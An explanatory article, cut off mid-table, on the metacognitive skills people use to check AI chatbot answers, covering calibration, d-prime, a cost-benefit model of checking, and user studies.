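# Checking AI-generated solutions: the metacognitive skills it takes and whether users develop them on difficult problems

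## What supervising an AI answer involves

Supervising an AI answer means deciding whether to accept it, check it, correct it or set it aside. People who use language-model assistants such as ChatGPT face this decision many times a day, often on subjects they know little about. The decision draws on knowledge of the subject and on metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied metacognition for half a century, mostly in learning and memory, but research on how it works when a machine has produced the answer is only a few years old.

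An imaginary physiotherapist has measured how far twelve patients can bend a knee before and after a six-week exercise programme. They gained five degrees on average, and she wants to know whether chance alone could easily produce a gain that large. She has never studied statistics, so she gives the numbers to a chatbot. It recommends a two-sample t-test, a standard method for comparing the averages of two groups, and does the arithmetic correctly. It gets a p-value of 0.23, meaning that a useless programme would produce a difference this large about 23 times in 100, and concludes that the data give no good evidence of improvement.

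The conclusion is wrong. A two-sample t-test assumes that the two sets of measurements come from different people, but here the same twelve people supplied both. The right method is a paired t-test, which uses each patient's own change. If the standard deviation is ten degrees between patients but only five degrees for their changes, the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.005 on the same data. The arithmetic in the reply is correct, so the physiotherapist would not find the error by rechecking the calculations.

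Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors. According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology, the 177 participants had an online textbook and search engines, a button under every reply for reporting problems, and a small bonus for using it. They had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who met errors scored 25–30% on the practice problems, against 60–66% on the same problems for learners whose chatbot made none. The researchers counted reports, so they would have missed any learner who noticed an error but didn't report it. Some participants had compared the reply with what they already knew, seen no conflict and looked no further, which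 works for someone who knows the subject.

### Three judgements about one answer

The physiotherapist has to decide whether the answer is right, how sure she is of that, and what to do next. These are separate judgments, though in practice they tend to merge into a feeling that the reply is fine. She might think the answer is right, without much confidence, and put it in her report anyway because the report is due. Or she might feel certain and still ask a colleague, because the clinic will drop the programme based on the answer.

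In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute. They asked participants who had used ChatGPT on a mathematical problem whether they thought the solution was correct and, separately, whether they could prove it. On the most complex problems, the share who said they could prove the solution was 13.8 percentage points lower than the share who thought it was correct. The sample was tiny (23 people in the last round), but the gap illustrates a common state of mind, in which people believe an answer while knowing they could not defend it.

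Users' confidence in their own verdict also differs from their confidence in the chatbot. The physiotherapist may think the chatbot is excellent at statistics and that she has almost no chance of catching its mistakes. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) cites a chess experiment in which players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on an AI's advice, while their confidence in the AI did not. That AI recommended decisions and did not write prose, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

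Researchers define the main failures by what the user does with an AI answer, which is all that other people can observe. Over-reliance means accepting answers that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting answers that are correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer in a hurry who pastes in code they only half trust is still over-relying on the AI if the code has a security hole.

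A user can get a good final score without supervising the AI well. Someone who accepts all 100 answers from a chatbot that gets 95 right will score 95% without catching any of the five errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this user as merely complying with the system, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Judging a user's supervision therefore requires both the error-catching rate (the share of wrong AI answers the user rejects or corrects) and the false-rejection rate (the share of correct answers the user rejects or changes for the worse).

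The physiotherapist can also suspend judgement, declining to decide because she does not know enough. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, note that suspending judgement and then gathering more information is often the best course when uncertainty and risk are both high. She might, for example, call a statistician.

### Monitoring and control

The psychologist John Flavell introduced the word metacognition in the early 1970s, adapting it from his earlier term "metamemory" (Georghiades, 2004). In 1979 he defined it as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena. One of his examples, from 1976, is realizing that you should double-check something before accepting it as fact, which fits chatbot users well. The encyclopedia entry *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) defines it more practically as the skills people use to plan their mental efforts,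 identify their errors, revise their strategies, and accept or reject their conclusions.

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object-level, where a person remembers, reads or calculates, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which starts an activity, keeps it going or stops it. They compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking doesn't tell a person what is happening at the other end, and control likewise provides no information about the object-level, so it has to be guided by monitoring.

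When the physiotherapist decides whether the chatbot chose the right test, she is doing object-level work, like any other reasoning about statistics. Monitoring is her judgement of how well she understands the reply, or how likely her verdict is to be right. Control is what she does based on that judgement, such as rereading the reply, looking up when a two-sample t-test applies, trying another method, or stopping.

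People who misjudge their own understanding tend to stop at the wrong time. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students studied a list of items at their own pace and were told to stay on each one until they were sure they would get it right on a later test. They recalled 49% of the items on that test. In Nelson and Narens's model, a learner sets a target level of mastery, keeps comparing it with their present level, and stops when they seem to have reached it. The students had a demanding target but apparently misjudged how close they were to it. Boredom may also have played a part, and Nelson and Narens called for more work on motivation.

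They also suggested that learners who judge an item straight after studying it may be relying on short-term memory, where the item is still fresh, and so predict later recall badly. Similarly, a user who has just read a clear explanation could mistake being able to follow it easily for being able to judge it.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Confidence can mislead in two ways, through poor calibration or poor metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that are correct. A well-calibrated person is right in 80% of the judgements they make with 80% confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their incorrect ones.

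A person can have good calibration without sensitivity, or sensitivity without good calibration. Two imaginary users, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 AI answers and get 70 verdicts right. Ana says she is 70% sure every time. Her calibration is perfect, but her sensitivity is zero because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong. Ben says 99% for each verdict he gets right and 95% for each one he gets wrong. His sensitivity is perfect, since any threshold between 95% and 99% separates his right verdicts from his wrong ones, but he is badly overconfident. Servajean and Servajean use a more extreme version of Ben, who gives 100% to correct answers and 99% to wrong ones.

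Suppose Ana and Ben each have time to recheck 30 verdicts, and that rechecking always shows whether a verdict is right. Ana can only pick at random, so she can expect to find nine of her 30 mistakes. Ben rechecks the 30 verdicts he was least sure of and finds all his mistakes. Left to himself, though, he might well recheck none of them, because 95% feels sure enough to stop. Ana at least knows that three in ten of her verdicts are wrong and that she needs help.

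Hard problems reduce sensitivity in particular. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that the same person will seem to have more of it on an easy task than on a hard one. Someone who is purely guessing cannot have any, because they have no way to tell which of their guesses are right. Researchers have formulas that adjust for difficulty when they compare people. If the physiotherapist cannot tell a suitable test from an unsuitable one, she cannot work out by introspection which of her verdicts to trust. She can still be calibrated if she says that she is guessing and puts her confidence at 50%. She can also suspend judgement, and new evidence, such as a page in a textbook, can then give her a better basis for a verdict.

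### Skill, subject knowledge and knowledge of how AI fails

A physiotherapist with excellent metacognition would know that she lacked the expertise to check the answer. She would still not find the error, because that requires knowing enough statistics to see that a two-sample test needs two separate groups of people. People can also have the skill to do a task but lack the metacognition to judge how well they did it. *Metacognitive deficits in major depressive disorder*, a clinical paper, describes people who perform well without realising it and so lack confidence in correct answers.

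How much subject knowledge a user needs to catch an error depends on the error. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI-written feedback on statistics exams. Some mistakes were easy to spot, such as when a student entered 0.30€ instead of 30 cents and the feedback did not treat the answer as correct. Eight pieces of feedback gave misleading explanations that confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order (mild, moderate, severe), with a nominal variable, whose categories have no order. A student who has not yet learned the distinction has little reason to doubt a well-written explanation that gets it wrong.

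Users also need to know how AI systems go wrong, and neither metacognition nor a statistics degree gives them that knowledge. Tankelevitch and colleagues observe that these systems can introduce subtle errors that a person would not make, so judging their output takes separate expertise. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and AI, likewise lists the ability to evaluate an AI's failure modes as a requirement beyond competence in the subject.

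In statistics, for example, *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (2024) categorised the errors that people and models made on the same kind of problem. People mostly mistook the type of task. Most of the models recognised the type but then chose a method whose conditions the data did not meet, as the physiotherapist's chatbot did. A teacher used to students' mistakes might see that the task type was right and stop checking carefully. The conditions for a t-test have not changed since 2024, but those models are long out of date, and a user who memorised their habits then would have to learn new ones now.

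Not knowing what a tool can do is easily mistaken for poor metacognition. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of data-science students, quotes one who complained of having to regenerate a whole result to change part of it. The student did not know that the tool had a command for partial edits, which the instructor had not demonstrated. The paper treats a lack of monitoring as a different problem, which is failing to notice and change a strategy that is not working.

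### What makes a domain difficult

Here, a difficult domain is a kind of problem that a given user could not reliably solve unaided, however capable the AI is. Choosing a significance test is difficult for a physiotherapist and routine for a statistician, and a better chatbot does not change that.

Difficulty for the AI follows a different scale. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 models, released up to the spring of 2026, 73 multiple-choice questions from a high-school statistics exam, a test for introductory college courses and an exam for first-year doctoral students. Overall scores ran from 55% to 78%. For most people the three exams would form a ladder, but the models did not climb it in order:

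| Model | High school | Introductory college | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 77.5% | 62.5% |

The doctoral exam had only eight such questions, so a single answer changes a score by 12.5 points and the last column is not enough evidence of a trend. The high-school scores are also flawed, because some questions required a result from an earlier question. The researchers sent each question separately, so no model could have answered those. Difficulty for the AI also changes with every release, even though the questions stay just as hard for students. On the college test, where half the questions depend on an image, Gemini 2.0 scored 47.5% and Gemini 3.1 scored 82.5%.

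How much supervision matters depends on how hard the problem is for the user and how hard it is for the AI. If a problem is too hard for the user but easy for the AI, accepting every answer works well. If it is easy for the user but hard for the AI, the user has a good chance of seeing the errors. The risk is greatest when the problem is too hard for the user and the AI sometimes fails, especially if it fails so rarely that it seems reliable. Even then, users can sometimes check a solution they could not have found themselves. Someone who cannot solve an equation can substitute the proposed value and see whether the two sides are equal, but the physiotherapist has no similar shortcut for checking the choice of a test.

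In the last round of the survey by Hümmer and colleagues, 74% of participants said they used AI for difficult problems, compared with 57% for simple ones and 48% for those they called complex. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck had moved from producing solutions to verifying them, though a small survey without a control group can only suggest this. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that when an AI works through many steps alone, its user has fewer chances to intervene and each later check matters more.

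The question is therefore what skill it takes to judge AI answers well, and whether people acquire it on problems they could not have solved themselves, where they need it most. Experience alone may not teach this skill. If the physiotherapist accepts the p-value of 0.23, the clinic drops the exercise programme, and she may never find out that the programme worked.

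## The skills used in checking an answer, step by step

The analysis of checking as a metacognitive task began with Tankelevitch and colleagues, who compared a user of generative AI to a manager delegating work to a team. The manager needs metacognition to know what she wants, explain it so the team can act on it, judge the team's work, and decide which jobs to delegate. The researchers drew on earlier psychology and on studies of programmers, writers and designers using AI tools. They ran no experiment, and in 2024 they noted a lack of studies that measured and manipulated users' self-confidence as they worked with generative AI.

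Applied to a single answer, and with some additions from later work, their analysis breaks checking into seven steps:

| Step | What the user starts from | What the step produces |
|---|---|---|
| Set a standard | The purpose of the question | What a good answer has to do |
| Form an expectation | Existing knowledge | A rough guess to compare with the answer |
| Notice gaps in understanding | The answer itself | Terms and leaps that the user can't follow |
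| Estimate the AI's reliability | The AI's record on similar questions | The chance that this answer is right |
| Estimate one's own ability | One's record on similar problems | The chance of catching an error |
| Choose a check | The gaps and both estimates | New evidence about the answer |
| Stop or suspend judgement | That evidence, the stakes and the cost of going on | A verdict, or a decision not to give one |

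In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) watched people do much of this work. Fifteen adults aged 21 to 78 each imagined themselves in two health situations, such as having migraines or high blood pressure, and thought aloud while they questioned a GPT-4o chatbot. The researchers did not score the chatbot's answers or the participants' judgments, so the study is much better evidence of what people try than of what works.

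### Before reading the answer

The physiotherapist wants to know whether her patients improved. She needs no statistics to decide that a good answer must account for how much each patient changed. The chatbot's two-sample test doesn't meet that standard because it doesn't pair measurements from the same person.

Users who set no standard of their own for an answer tend to take one from the reply. Some participants in the health study asked the chatbot for short lists or ordered explanations, and six felt more confident that they were asking in the right way when it complied. A tidy list is easier to read, but the format doesn't show whether the medical advice is correct. Users can also lose sight of their standard during a conversation. One participant had meant to ask about treatment, but the chatbot asked about her lifestyle and she "just followed that instead". Another participant returned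 to his priority by typing it out again.

An expectation is most useful if the user forms it before reading the reply, so that the reply cannot influence it. The physiotherapist could first look at her twelve pairs of measurements. With an average gain of five degrees and a standard deviation of five, about ten of the twelve patients would have improved, so she might expect at least some evidence of a benefit. A p-value of 0.23 would then surprise her, and although this would not prove the chatbot wrong, she would have reason to look further. A participant in the health study saw the danger of having no expectation. Given a list of possible causes, she thought she might start with the first one and "convince myself that that's what it is".

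Expectations mislead when the user and the AI make the same mistake. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had no information about an AI's accuracy used their agreement with it to decide how much to rely on it, but only when they were very confident in themselves. A physiotherapist who half remembers that a t-test compares two averages would see that the chatbot agreed with her and become more confident in the wrong answer.

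### Reading the answer and weighing it

People think less about text that is easy to process, so readers often fail to notice what they do not understand. Three older participants in the health study got around this by rewriting the chatbot's replies in their own words, which helped them see what was still missing.

Others noticed that they did not understand something but misjudged why. Four participants, all older adults, lost confidence when the chatbot used medical terms they did not know. They assumed it had misunderstood them and often rewrote the question. If the term was the correct name for what they had described, looking it up would have helped them more.

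To estimate the AI's reliability, five participants first asked it questions they could already answer, such as "what are migraines?" This is a sensible way to expose a very bad chatbot, but it reveals less about a good one, which may define migraine perfectly and still go wrong on an unusual combination of symptoms. The typical mistake at this step is to judge a particular answer by a general impression of the AI. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, so, as Tankelevitch and colleagues point out, a user who gets a bad answer may not know whether to blame the wording, the system or chance.

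Users must also estimate how likely they are to catch an error. Tankelevitch and colleagues treat this self-confidence as central to evaluating AI output. Users can overestimate or underestimate their ability. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study of logical reasoning in which poor performers overrated themselves and so relied too little on an AI's advice. Users who overrate their ability to spot errors may likewise miss the error in a wrong answer and accept it.

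Asking people how well they monitor their own thinking does not solve the problem. Participants in the health study gave themselves an average of 16 out of 19 on a metacognitive awareness questionnaire, but while thinking aloud they described heavy demands that the questionnaire had not captured. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) found that people who rated their own monitoring more highly were, on average, worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. A record of past checks, including errors discovered later, would be a better basis for the estimate.

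### Choosing a check and deciding when to stop

The physiotherapist can check the answer in several ways, which catch different errors. She could re-derive it, but repeating the sums would not help, and she lacks the knowledge to work from the original question.

She could instead test a case where she knows what the answer should be. Suppose all twelve patients had gained exactly five degrees. That should count as strong evidence of improvement, but the two-sample test would still give a p-value of 0.23 because the patients differ so much from one another to begin with. This check exposes the error and requires no theory, but she would think of it only if she already suspected that it matters which measurements come from the same patient.

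She could look up the method. Five participants in the health study compared the chatbot's replies with websites they trusted, such as Mayo Clinic and WebMD. Three asked the chatbot for references, but these were sometimes research papers they could not follow, and their confidence fell.

Her best option may be to split the task by asking which test the chatbot used, what that test assumes, and whether her data meet those assumptions. She cannot judge the choice of test as a whole, but if the chatbot correctly replies that the test assumes two separate groups of people, she can tell that it doesn't fit her data, because she had only one group. Some problems don't divide as well. Ramesh and colleagues point out that symptoms often have to be considered together, since migraine with visual disturbances can call for a different reply from headache alone.

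People tend to choose easy checks, even ones that could not reveal the error that matters. Six participants checked whether the chatbot's opening lines restated their question correctly, and took this as a sign that the rest would be on track. But a chatbot can restate a question correctly and still answer it wrongly. Five focused on headings and highlighted phrases, and four skipped to the closing summary.

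The last step is deciding when to stop checking. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe research by the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman in which people who spent longer on a reasoning problem became willing to answer with less confidence, even when they could reply "I don't know". Long AI answers take a lot of effort to evaluate, so users may also accept them with less confidence, though Tankelevitch and colleagues raise this as a question for future research.

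Some people have the opposite problem and carry on too long. Five participants in the health study kept rewording their questions and getting much the same reply, unsure whether to persist or change their approach. Setting a rule in advance can help with both problems. Four participants decided to stop consulting the chatbot once it mentioned medications or tests. They only had to recognise that the advice had reached a subject on which they should not rely on a chatbot, without judging whether it was right.

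### Framing, judging and steering

*Framing, Judging, Steering* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) groups the work into three skills that teachers could assess separately. Framing means turning a vague problem into a well-specified task, with criteria for an adequate solution, before using the AI. Judging means finding errors and unstated assumptions in the output and deciding how far to rely on it. Steering means correcting the AI to bring its output closer to what the user needs.

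The model applies Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control to a case where the AI does the object-level work. The user's judging is monitoring, and their steering is control. Monitoring is harder in this case because users have to assess a source whose competence differs from their own and is hidden from them. The model also adds the step of setting standards, which Tankelevitch and colleagues discussed mainly as part of prompting. Users need these standards before they can compare an answer with them. Apartsin and Aperstein argue that later steering cannot make up for a badly framed task, and that users cannot correct flaws they have not detected.

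The model's practical appeal is that it helps diagnose where a student went wrong. Three students may hand in the same flawed analysis, one because she asked the wrong question, another because he missed the error, and a third because he saw the error but told the AI only to "improve this". They need different lessons, and a single score for "prompting" would not show which lesson each student needs.

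So far, Apartsin and Aperstein have tested the model only on 80 simulated learners. GPT-4o-mini played students in ten subjects, each strong or weak at each skill, and GPT-4o graded their work. Making a simulated student strong at framing raised the framing grade by 0.62 points on a three-point scale and hardly changed the other grades. The gain for steering was 0.43 points. The researchers chose which planted errors a strong or weak judge would flag, so they fixed the judging result themselves. The experiment shows that the grader can distinguish skills that its designers had already separated. In real students, the skills might rise and fall together.

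Apartsin and Aperstein also cite an analysis of 16,851 exchanges between university students and ChatGPT. Students explicitly verified the output in about 4% of the exchanges and made corrective edits in about 2.5%. The true share of answers they checked could be much higher, because chat logs don't include checking done in a textbook or in their heads.

### When a check pays

Checking takes time and can lead a user to reject a correct answer. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, B the gain from using a right answer and L the loss from using a wrong one. Let h be the share of wrong answers the user catches, f the share of right answers they reject and c the value of the time spent checking. Assume that a rejected answer brings neither gain nor loss.

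Someone who accepts the answer unchecked can expect:

pB − (1 − p)L

Someone who checks keeps only the right answers that they do not wrongly reject, suffers only from the wrong ones that they miss, and pays for the check:

p(1 − f)B − (1 − p)(1 − h)L − c

Subtracting the former from the latter gives the gain from checking:

(1 − p)hL − pfB − c

The net value of checking an answer is the losses avoided by catching errors, minus the benefits lost by rejecting right answers and the effort of the check. Suppose that the AI is right 90% of the time, a right answer gains the user 20 points, a wrong one loses her 100, she wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, and a check takes effort worth 2 points. If she catches 80% of errors, checking gains her 8 − 1.8 − 2 = 4.2 points on average. If she catches only 30%, it gains her 3 − 1.8 − 2 = −0.8, so she would do slightly better to accept the answer unchecked.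 She breaks even if she catches 38% of errors.

Users can also set the answer aside, which is worth zero. The best choice then depends on the stakes as well as on skill. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected results are:

| Loss from a wrong answer | Accept unchecked | Check, catching 30% | Check, catching 80% | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 8 | 7.2 | 12.2 | 0 |
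| 150 | 3 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 300 | −12 | −6.8 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 800 | −62 | −41.8 | −1.8 | 0 |

When the stakes are low, nobody needs to check. When a wrong answer loses 300 points, the weak checker does better by checking than by accepting the answer unchecked, but she still expects to lose points, so she should suspend judgement or find help. An expert who could always tell whether the answer was right would be worth up to 18 points to her.

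Overestimating one's ability to catch errors does more harm when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. A user who believes she catches 80% of errors but catches only 30% loses just 0.8 points by checking when the penalty is 100 points. When the penalty is 300, she expects to gain 8.2 points by checking but loses 6.8, although she could have set the answer aside and lost nothing.

More accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile. If the AI in the original example were right 99% of the time, even the strong checker would lose about 3.2 points by checking. But the formula leaves out some benefits of checking. A user who corrects a wrong answer, instead of just dropping it, also gets the benefit of a right one, and anyone who checks may learn something for next time. The biggest practical difficulty is that users don't know p or h and have to estimate both, with little information to base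 the estimates on when the subject is unfamiliar.

### Does the skill carry over between subjects?

If metacognition is a general ability, someone who can tell when she is wrong about physiotherapy should also be fairly good at telling when she is wrong about statistics. Psychologists have tested this by measuring the same people on several tasks. They usually compare metacognitive efficiency, which is metacognitive sensitivity adjusted for how well the person does on the task. None of the experiments described here involved AI; participants answered questions themselves and rated their confidence in each answer.

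Overall confidence carries over fairly well from one task to another. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (2022), 473 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and which of two countries had more inhabitants. Their confidence on the two tasks correlated at 0.52. The correlation was only 0.09 for metacognitive efficiency, which is how well people could tell their good answers from their bad ones.

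Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, found metacognitive ability to be much more general. An earlier meta-analysis had found that it correlated between perceptual tasks, but had left unclear whether it also correlated between perception and memory. Mazancieux and colleagues gave 181 young adults 40 two-choice questions on each of four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, comparing numbers of dots, and mentally manipulating letters and numbers. They estimated correlations in metacognitive efficiency of 0.28 to 0.69 between pairs of tasks, and five of the six were statistically credible. Taken at face value, a general ability would account for 7% to 48% of the differences between people, depending on the pair.

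These figures depend heavily on the statistical method. Mazancieux and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's scores together and allows for the uncertainty in each. When they calculated each person's score separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25. They blamed the drop on the small number of questions per task, and their simulations supported the hierarchical method. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment*, a preprint, reanalysed the same data and found other problems: many scores were close to the maximum, the two-choice format had inflated accuracy, and some confidence ratings were missing.

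Later studies mostly support a modest general ability. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* (2023) reports that people with higher metacognitive efficiency in memory tended to have higher efficiency in perception too, in age groups ranging from 18 to 27 up to older adults. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* (Mazancieux, Hat and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 participants, and found weak generality, with one component for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks.

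Chatbot users' questions are nearly all cognitive, but a person's metacognitive ability can vary even between cognitive tasks. In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) tested vision, memory and two areas of factual knowledge, nutrition and global economics. Across the different kinds of task, people's metacognition shared at most 15–20% of its variance. The lowest correlation was between nutrition and economics, even though the researchers had matched those two tasks for performance and made them look alike. Of the pairs tested, this one is the most like asking a chatbot about diet and then about mortgages.

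Poor measurement could explain some of the weak results. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) found that, among measures that adjust for task performance, none had a test-retest reliability above 0.5, even with 400 trials per person. Such noise makes correlations look smaller than they are. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.18 between them will appear as 0.09. The reliability figures come from a single dataset, but they are a good reason not to treat a weak correlation as proof that no general ability exists.

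Even a strong general ability would not replace knowledge of the subject. For this reason, Apartsin and Aperstein predict that judging will transfer between subjects less readily than framing, though they have not yet tested this. Setting a standard, splitting a task and making a stopping rule seem likely to transfer more readily than judging, since they require less knowledge of the subject.

People's beliefs about their own ability may not carry over well from one domain to another either. Lund and colleagues suggest that the low correlation between nutrition and economics could reflect people's different prior beliefs about their own metacognition. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* (2025) found that 330 people revised such beliefs separately for each domain. A user who discovers that she missed a serious error in a statistical answer may therefore become more careful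 with statistics but stay just as sure of herself when she asks about tax.

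## How skill at judging AI answers is measured

The simplest way to measure how well someone supervises an AI is to count how many of its answers they judge correctly, but this count can fail to reflect their skill at all. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Carla accepts every answer, while Dev catches 12 of the 20 errors but also rejects 12 of the 80 right answers. Both judge 80 answers correctly, even though only Dev caught any errors.

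| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

Carla and Dev give the same number of correct verdicts, but only Dev shows any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Carla would have given the same 100 verdicts even if every AI answer had been wrong.

### Measuring discrimination

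Psychologists combine the error-catching rate and the false-rejection rate into a single number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Suppose every AI answer makes Dev suspicious to some degree, and wrong answers tend to make him more suspicious than right ones, with some overlap. The theory assumes that his suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of answer and, in its simplest form, that both curves have the same spread. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, so the curve for right answers can be centred on 0 and the curve for wrong answers on d′. Dev rejects an answer when his suspicion exceeds some threshold t.

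Let h be his error-catching rate and f his false-rejection rate. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z reverses it, turning a share back into a position on the curve. Then:

f = Φ(−t), so z(f) = −t

h = Φ(d′ − t), so z(h) = d′ − t

Subtracting the first result from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

For Dev, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.15) is −1.04, so d′ is about 1.29. If he saw a right answer and a wrong one side by side, he would pick out the wrong one about 82% of the time. A d′ of zero means a user rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

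Dev's threshold is 1.04. If he became more suspicious and lowered it to 0.5, he would catch 79% of the errors but reject 31% of the right answers. His correct verdicts would fall from 80 to 71, although his d′ would not change. This could still be sensible if the AI's errors were dangerous. A threshold of about 1.7 would give him the most correct verdicts, 83, but that is only three more than Carla gets without reading anything.

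Carla's d′ is harder to calculate because z(0) is minus infinity. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of language models, describes standard corrections for such extreme rates. A common one adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total number of answers. This changes Carla's rates to 0.5/21 and 0.5/81 and gives her a d′ of 0.52. That looks like modest skill, but the value is above zero only because she saw fewer wrong answers than right ones. With 50 of each, the same correction would give her a d′ of zero. Researchers should therefore report both rates alongside d′.

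A single pair of rates also can't show whether the two bell curves have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits language models' confidence with a fuller model that estimates the spreads and the threshold as well.

### Measuring confidence

Dev's d′ describes his verdicts but not whether he knows which of them to trust. For that, researchers ask people how confident they are in each verdict and compare the ratings with the results. There are four common measures:

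- **Confidence minus accuracy** is the average confidence minus the share of verdicts that are correct.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.
- **The area under the curve (AUC)** is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half.
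- **Metacognitive efficiency** is meta-d′/d′, where meta-d′ expresses the information in the confidence ratings on the same scale as d′.

Ana and Ben, the imaginary users who each got 70 of 100 verdicts right, score very differently on the first three measures. Ana was 70% confident in every verdict, while Ben was 99% confident when he was right and 95% when he was wrong.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Perfect score |
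|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 | +27.8 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Confidence minus accuracy shows whether someone is overconfident overall. Researchers calculate it from ratings of individual answers or from one estimate of the total score at the end. It does not measure sensitivity, and overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. It also changes with the difficulty of the questions, even if the person judges answers the same way. Someone who always reports 75% confidence will look overconfident by 25 points on a test where they get half the questions right, and underconfident by 15 points on one where they get 90% right.

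The Brier score, devised for weather forecasts, penalizes confident mistakes most. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, so researchers can safely base payments on it. But it combines calibration, sensitivity and difficulty in one number. Ana gets a better score than Ben, although only Ben's ratings help identify which verdicts are wrong. A user like Ana, with perfect calibration and no sensitivity, would score 0.25 on a test where she gets half the answers right and a better 0.09 on one where she gets 90% right.

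The AUC measures sensitivity and ignores calibration, so Ben gets a perfect score despite being 95% sure of his mistakes. It can't be calculated for people who get every question right or every question wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with a six-question final test, excluded 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI for this reason. The remaining 82 had a mean AUC of 0.75, but each person's AUC was based on at most nine comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. A person's AUC may also be low only because the questions were hard.

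Meta-d′/d′ is meant to remove this last problem. Servajean and Servajean define meta-d′ as the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. If Dev's meta-d′ were 0.97, his efficiency would be 0.97/1.29, or 0.75, meaning his confidence ratings reflected only part of the information behind his verdicts. A ratio of 1 would mean they reflected all of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if people learn something between giving a verdict and rating their confidence in it.

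A comparison of GPT-5 with two other language models shows how the ratio separates the two abilities. GPT-5 had more than twice the d′ of the other models at telling whether someone had deleted the word "the" from a sentence. But Servajean and Servajean found no conclusive practical difference in how well the three models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, relative to their d′.

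The meta-d′/d′ ratio ignores calibration, and it works badly on the hardest problems. When d′ is close to zero, tiny changes in it change the ratio greatly. For example, someone who is almost guessing, with a d′ of 0.1 and a meta-d′ of 0.2, gets an efficiency of 2. Recent studies have also challenged the belief that the ratio is independent of task performance and general overconfidence. It was designed for tasks with two possible responses, which suits accepting or rejecting an answer but not choosing among five options. It also needs a lot of data. Servajean and Servajean collected at least 10,000 judgements per task from each model, far more than a person could give in an experiment.

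### Reasoning with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025; research later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*) applied some of these measures to people solving problems with ChatGPT. Participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The questions require no legal knowledge, but they are hard. In an earlier study, 3,543 people got an average of 9.45 right without help.

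In Study 1, 246 people in the United States saw each question next to a chat window with GPT-4o. They had to send at least one message per question and could copy the question into the chat with a button. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. Study 2 repeated the experiment with a new AI group and a group without AI.

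| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
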